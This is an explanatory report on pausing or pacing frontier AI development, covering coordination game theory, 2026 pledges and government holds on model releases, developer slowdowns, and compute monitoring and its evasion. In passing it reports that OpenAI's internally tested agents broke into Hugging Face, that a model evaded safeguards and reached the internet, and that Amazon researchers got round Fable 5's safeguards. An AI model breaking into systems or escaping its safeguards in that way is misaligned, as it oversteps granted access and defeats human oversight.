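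In October 2026, NPR's *All Things Considered* broadcast *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, in which Fountain (2026) asked whether AI's leaders could follow the scientists' example. Fountain described the obstacle as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The programme *Here & Now* covered the subject the next day in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (KASU, 2026). Axios had earlier called the same obstacle a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Taken literally, the two descriptions refer to different games with different remedies.

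### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A developer that slows down alone gets 0. The payoff to a developer that races alone is disputed.

| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival slows | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if the winner keeps the prize | 4 | 1 |
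| Race, if the racer shares the danger | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone gives a developer 4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The developer gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 3.

Racing alone might pay only 2, because an uncontrollable AI system would harm the company that built it along with everyone else. Each developer then does best by matching its rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If $p$ is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing pays $3p$ on average and racing pays $2p + (1-p)$, or $1 + p$. Slowing is the better choice when

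$$3p > 1 + p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Verification helps in the assurance game because evidence that the rival has slowed down raises $p$. It achieves nothing by itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that knew its rival had stopped would still race and get a payoff of 4.

Penalties change this. Suppose a government fines a developer $F$ for racing, and inspectors catch it with probability $d$. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better than slowing by exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so slowing becomes the better choice when

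$$d \times F > 1$$

With a fine of 2, the inspectors would need to catch more than half of all breaches. Verification becomes useful in this game once detected breaches are penalized.

A rival developer can impose the penalty without a government, by racing again as soon as it detects cheating. Compared with a pause that both keep, the cheater then gains 1 in each month that it goes undetected and loses 2 in each month afterwards. This deters cheating well unless a few months' lead is enough to win the race permanently. Some people in AI think it could be, because they expect automated AI research to speed up whoever has the lead.

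Having more developers makes assurance harder. Suppose there are seven, as in the LessWrong proposal, and a single racer is enough to ruin the pause for the rest. If each of the other six slows down with probability $q$, independently of the others, slowing is worthwhile only when

$$q^6 > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{that is, when } q > 0.89$$

Two developers can manage a pause if each is slightly more than 50% confident that the other will comply, but in a group of seven, each must be almost certain that the others will.

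### Which game do developers think they are playing?

Requests for a joint slowdown do not show which game developers are in. In both games, every developer would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, so even one that intended to cheat would have reason to support an agreement. The games differ in what a developer would do if it knew that all its rivals had stopped.

Some people at the leading companies talk as if they would stop too. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared an AI that rapidly improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest". Anthropic's institute has written that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or pause temporarily, as the writer Robin Sloan notes. OpenAI provided somewhat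 better evidence after the July break-in, when it paused parts of its frontier development without waiting for anyone else. But it had an urgent security problem to fix, and a partial pause does not show that it would give up a lead.

Amodei's argument that the prize is too attractive for anyone to reliably slow down fits the prisoner's dilemma better. So does much of the debate in Washington, where policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. That fear makes sense in either game, because a player who slows down alone gets 0 in both. A government is in the prisoner's dilemma only if it would keep racing even after China had verifiably stopped. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of military power probably would. Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, has warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

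AI developers may also expect different payoffs from racing. A company that trusted its own work more than other people's, as many of Berg's colleagues did, would expect to gain 4 by racing alone, even if its rivals each expected only 2. It would race, and its rivals would race too once they realised this, so one overconfident developer is enough to end the pause.

Most developers are probably unsure. Let $m$ be the probability that a developer assigns to sharing the danger if it races alone. The average payoff from racing alone is then $2m + 4(1-m)$, or $4 - 2m$, and slowing is the better choice when

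$$3p > p(4-2m) + (1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p \times m > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A developer that is 80% sure of the danger and 60% sure that its rival will hold back multiplies the two and gets 0.48, which is too low to keep it from racing. Stronger evidence on either point could change its decision. Another serious accident could make it surer of the danger, and a better way of checking on competitors could make it surer of its rival without changing anyone's mind about AI.

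### Conditional commitments

A developer that fears slowing down alone can promise to slow down if others do too. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes such a scheme. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model had such a capability, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, restrict access to similar ones already in use, and stop publishing related research. The other developers would hear of it and do the same. They would all resume once they understood the capability, had taken adequate precautions and had met agreed safety thresholds.

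Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tells the others when one developer's model fails. These three mainly give each developer more confidence that the others will pause, so they suit the assurance game, although a binding contract could also impose penalties. In the fourth, the law requires developers to test and pause, and fines could then change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

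The scheme left its hardest terms undefined, including how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. It required developers to keep the weights of frontier models private, because nobody can withdraw a file that others have downloaded. Alaga and Schuett cited a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing was easy in 2023, when outside testers had found no such capabilities in the models they examined. The break-in of July 2026 was the kind of event the scheme was meant to address, but OpenAI's rivals had no duty to pause with it.

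The LessWrong proposal of May 2026 is aimed at researchers instead of companies. The idea came partly from the biologists who gave up work towards mirror life. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least $K$ months if at least $N$ employees of every frontier developer signed the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The organisers would first run a survey to find out what values of $N$ and $K$ people would accept. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but until the condition was met, the organisers would publish only a running total for each company, without naming it.

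Unlike the July petition, this pledge is a promise, and it removes the risk of slowing down alone. In the assurance game, signing is safe. If too few people sign, everyone carries on as before, and if enough do, everyone prefers to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, signing is just as easy, but once staff stop work, each company has a reason to replace them or order them back, and the pledge includes no penalty for that.

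Requiring signatures from every developer also gives the staff of each one a veto. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of reaching $N$, the chance that all of them would is $0.8^7$, or 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises the chance to 33%, but those companies could then keep racing. The author asks whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile, and suspects that Chinese researchers who signed would face more government scrutiny and worse consequences than losing a job. Many researchers in the United States would also run a serious risk, because foreigners on a common type of work visa have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs. The author has not found a risk-free way to confirm where signatories work without alerting their employers.

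One reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, so a walkout might achieve little. The reader also estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would fail unless xAI's staff joined it. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but conceded that it may soon be too late for a walkout to have a major effect. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

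## What attempts have been made to slow or steer AI research?

From 2017 to 2025, people who wanted to slow or steer AI research mostly wrote principles and open letters, and the leading developers kept training more capable models. In 2026 the US government briefly held back three finished models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their training.

### Principles in 2017, a staged release in 2019

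In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on catastrophic risks, brought more than 100 AI researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Leaders of AI laboratories agreed to the list, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. Most of the principles were very broad, but two concerned the race to build AI: teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly should be subject to strict controls.

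The principles fail the first test because they restricted nothing in particular. The participants did not name any experiment to put off. It is also hard to say whether developers complied, since a company could reconcile almost any project with the principles.

Blue and Hogan criticise the 2017 principles for copying the weaknesses of the 1975 model. Invited experts again set the agenda, and many of them had a stake in the research going ahead. The 2017 meeting also lacked the main strengths of the earlier one, which were that Berg's committee had named two classes of experiment and that the NIH was ready to turn the scientists' advice into conditions on grants.

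In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user typed, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a paper on the method and released a small version with less than a tenth of the weights. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of rented computing.

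The staged release of GPT-2 lasted nine months and did not slow research at OpenAI or elsewhere. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. It kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model, which served its business interests and addressed its concerns about misuse.

### The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a ban

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. The precedents they cited were human cloning, changes to the human germline and research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

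No leading developer agreed to pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Google said in May that it was training a new model called Gemini, which it released in December. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 within the six months, but that was because developers needed longer to build one, not because they had paused.

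Berg and his co-signatories gave up experiments of their own in 1974. Most of the people who signed the 2023 call for a pause had no frontier model to stop training, and were asking companies to interrupt their main business. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not commit them to any action.

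The Future of Life Institute made a larger demand in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety, including five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right.

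The proposed ban set conditions for ending it but no end date. Biologists in 1974 could expect a decision at a meeting seven months away, whereas a company that accepted this ban would not know when it might end or who would judge whether scientists agreed. Developers did not accept it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, the danger that one of the 2017 principles addressed.

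### Pacing the Frontier

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios. Seven weeks later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Pacing the Frontier", the statement by employees of AI companies, appeared a week later, on 28 July.

The signatories warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort" to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

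On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count from LinkedIn, in which the early signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more likely to sign. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

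OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for tools to do so. Meta was divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

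The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not in July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They also disagreed about what should happen later, as shown by comments some of them added, which are described in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

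Critics objected to the statement for opposing reasons. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of Amodei and the other bosses who had signed, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected established companies of using safety to keep out competitors. Nate Soares, of the AI safety institute MIRI, thought the wording far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

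Sinofsky had a point, since OpenAI had paused some training a week before the statement came out. But one company's pause would not stop the others, and the signatories were asking for a way to deal with that. By the four tests, the statement is only a request for somebody to make restraint possible. It required nothing of anyone, so it cannot show whether these companies would slow down together.

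### The US government holds back three models

Two days before Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). The government took much stronger action ten days later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using both models. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for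 everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given no specific details of its concern. The company obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

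Officials let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of security problems and more joint research, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic complied with the suspension, withdrawing its best public model the same day, although it had an obvious commercial reason to resist and thought the order mistaken. A government can clearly stop an American company from selling a model, at least for 18 days. It is doubtful that this made anyone safer. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but the government did not publish its own case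 for comparison.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview for about 20 partners on 26 June, and Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He also told them that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

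OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and it began discussing the release with officials before the order against Anthropic. After that order, though, OpenAI could easily guess that it might receive a similar one if it refused.

Both measures restricted the release of models, but neither stopped a company from training a model, testing it or using it to build the next one. The order against Anthropic came closest to restricting research, because it covered the company's own foreign employees, some of whom presumably used the models in their work. Under export law, letting a foreigner in the United States use a controlled technology can count as an export, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could apply even to staff who reached a model indirectly through other software. Officials have not imposed such controls on a model still in training, but doing so could keep much of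 a developer's staff from working on it.

Controls on release would have done little to prevent the summer's worst accident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other was a version of GPT-5.6, which officials had just spent two weeks treating with caution.

### Would China pause?

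In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's main objection to slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios). The economist Christian Catalini had earlier raised a similar objection to "Pacing the Frontier", asking why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves.

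This is a good argument against a unilateral American pause. It is less persuasive against a joint pause that each side could verify, because it relies on the assumption that China would refuse or cheat. Dean Ball, of OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Amodei accepts part of Bessent's case. In January 2026 he doubted that anyone would slow down reliably, but in September *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

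In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about a pause. He also disputes what he takes to be Amodei's view that good choices can make the risks very small without an international agreement. He thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much too short for it to slow down alone for that long. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead. The plan gives China a chance to prove Bessent wrong, but it depends on the United States being able to restart before a short lead disappears.

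Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent told reporters that the leaders also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. Neither president is on record as agreeing to any slowdown. The two governments could discuss one in the regular dialogue on AI that they announced in September, along with a channel for reporting incidents.

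### Bills in Congress and a British proposal

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in how far they would reach into research.

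Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The main requirement in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is that developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would restrict research and development. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would begin in mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher.

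Amodei also wants Congress to regulate more than the release of models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas.

Companies do not always lobby for what their leaders say in public. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored one of the strictest state laws on frontier AI, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI's public statements about the pace of AI development are therefore a poor guide to which bills it will support.

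On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. These aims would steer AI development without halting it. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter, so domestic restrictions are unlikely soon.

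### Slowdowns that developers have carried out

OpenAI and Anthropic have held back some of their own work without waiting for a law.

| When in 2026 | Developer | Work it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face, and the need for better monitoring |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model outside high-security computers | Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
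| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model had evaded safeguards and reached the internet |
| November to at least January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Safety and security, without any particular incident |

Pre-training is the long text-prediction stage, and reinforcement learning is the later practice on scored tasks.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of development for safety. The company used the time to strengthen its test environments and to monitor more of its training. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI also now expects staff to pause any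 activity that sets off a serious alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's safety policy, which dates from 2023, committed it to pausing development of any model that reached a "critical" level of danger until it had better protections. This commitment was tested in August 2026, when the company found that it could not rule out such a level of cyberattack ability in its Astra model. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and left many tasks on hold, but continued some training and testing under tighter security. It also began rewriting the policy. On 3 September, 27 days after announcing the problem, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

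OpenAI has also published unusually good evidence about whether the restriction changed the outcome. In the week after 7 August, the chips it assigned to Astra in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The chips it assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Let $A$ be Astra's earlier share of the chips and $O$ the share of all the other models. Then

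$$0.172 \times O = 0.85 \times 0.592 \times A, \qquad O \approx 2.9A$$

Astra had been using about a quarter of the total. The chips that nobody reassigned came to $0.15 \times 0.592 \times A$, or about $0.09A$, out of a total of $3.9A$. Overall use therefore fell by only about 2%.

Restricting Astra may still have been worthwhile, because Astra was the model that worried people. But the restriction slowed work on one model and hardly reduced the computing used for research. OpenAI similarly concluded that computing power stays valuable when new controls arrive and researchers find other uses for it. Berg's moratorium likewise left biologists free to do other experiments.

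Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to hold back. In August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November many employees of both companies doubted that anyone could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. On the question of keeping such models for internal use, an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, as the Hugging Face break-in also showed.

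On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

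A fixed wait does little while people still take months to develop each model. It matters more as AI takes over the work, because it puts a ceiling on the number of generations in a year. If each new model had to wait $w$ days before helping to build the next, and everything else took no time at all, the ceiling would be

$$\frac{365}{w}$$

A wait of 14 days would allow 26 generations a year, while 60 days would allow six and 90 days four. Anthropic's wait would therefore barely restrain the runaway self-improvement it is meant to prevent, though Amodei calls it only a small first step. Even the longer wait would leave researchers free to keep using the previous model, much as OpenAI's researchers moved their chips from Astra to other work.

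Each company set the terms of its own slowdown and could end it at any time. In September, five state legislators had asked for something stronger in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They wanted frontier developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing and let outsiders verify that everyone was following it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced delays separately, and neither company has made its delay depend on what the other does.

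## Which parts of AI research could be restricted and monitored?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided how far to hold back their own work, and outsiders had no way to check their claims. Rivals who distrust each other would need rules about things an inspector can find or count. Some parts of AI research suit such rules much better than others.

| Part of AI research | What a rule would bind | How a breach might show | Main way round the rule |
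|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Who may own large clusters, and where | Satellite images, power use, sales records | Smuggling, small or hidden sites |
| Large training runs | The number of operations used | Inspections, measurements at data centres | Better methods, many small sites |
| Training data | Access to hazardous material, or to another model's answers | Access records | Old copies, false identities |
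| Skilled people | What researchers may work on | Interviews, whistleblowers | Moving abroad, secret state projects |
| Published methods | Publishing, teaching and funding | The publication itself | Keeping results private |
| Model weights | Who may hold or release the file | A public release | Hidden copies |
| Automated AI research | What models do inside a company | Records of what the chips run | Disguising it as ordinary work |

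### Chips and data centres

New chips are the easiest thing to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count AI chips as they leave the factory and follow each one to a registered data centre.

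Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite surveys by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the buildings for only 15%. A government could do better, since Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

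Larger data centres are easier to spot from outside. Researchers often measure their size in H100s, a unit named after an Nvidia chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred fit in a shipping container and draw no more power than many ordinary businesses. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the software could, but owners can also try to hide large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

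A hidden site of that size could do a great deal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 H100s working efficiently perform $10^{22}$ operations in 7.3 days. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would perform $10^{26}$ operations in

$$7.3 \times \frac{10^{26}}{10^{22}} \times \frac{16}{10{,}000} \approx 117 \text{ days}$$

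That is ten times the amount of training at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

American export controls provide the best evidence on enforcement. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and press investigations, and the rest is estimated undetected smuggling.

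In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). They allege that he and two associates sold the servers to a company in South-East Asia, which sent them on. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how dummy servers were allegedly used to get past the manufacturer's auditors and a Commerce Department inspection. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, of Reuters, report that surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to remove labels from real servers and put them on the dummies. If the charges are true, inspectors who count servers also need to check that the chips inside are running.

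Customs records can reveal what site visits miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

Smuggling on this scale shows that a rule is hard to enforce when the buyer's government does not want to help. Under a joint agreement, China would have promised to find and register the same chips, and its police could search for them. The smuggling record is therefore better evidence about one-sided controls than about mutual ones. But because of the smuggling, inspectors would start with sales records that place many chips in the wrong country.

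### Training runs above a threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report very large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no such regime has an independent technical way to check that developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every run.

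Inspectors with access to a data centre could check much more. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on connections fast enough only for running models. They could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, and repeat part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to work in known facilities of any size. But the cheaper methods, which would let permitted work continue without constant visits, are mostly prototypes, and they would have to withstand tampering by a government.

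Developers can also stay under a threshold without hiding anything. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to get frontier capabilities from a smaller training run: training an existing small model further, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, or letting the finished model do more computing for each answer. None of the existing legal thresholds count computing done after training. A developer could also spread one large run over many small sites, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that frontier companies still publish research on how to do this efficiently.

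### How quickly a threshold loses its grip

Algorithmic progress weakens even a threshold that everyone obeys. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need, after $t$ years,

$$\frac{10^{26}}{r^t}$$

A commonly quoted value for $r$ is three, which gives $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ after three years. This value comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as a halving every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a factor of about 2.7 a year.

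More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on a common scale of capability and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has so far reached each level of capability with the least compute.

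The last column of the table below shows how long it would take before 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored in one place, could train the model in a year. At their rate, 16 H100s perform about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations a year, so the wait is $\ln 200 / \ln r$.

| Yearly factor | Source | Operations needed after three years | Wait until 16 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
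| 2 | Epoch AI, low end | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 7.6 years |
| 3 | Commonly quoted | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.8 years |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 3.0 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.3 years |
| 60 | MIRI | $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.3 years |

The range is wide because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, capability tests soon become too easy, and most estimates leave out much of the training after pre-training. Ho describes a criticism that one of his own papers assumed every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given time. Correcting that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

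The estimates also measure different things. The least compute that can produce a dangerous capability matters most to a regulator, which is a reason to take MIRI's high figure seriously. But some models need little training compute because they learned from models that needed far more. In an early example of this technique, called distillation, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A ban on large training runs would stop developers from training new models to distill from, but the existing ones would remain.

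Such a ban might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of $3 \times 10^{16}$. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two innovations that, like this one, became more valuable as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. If so, a threshold would last longer than the table suggests. But Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, probably because of better data.

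### A draft agreement to forestall superintelligence

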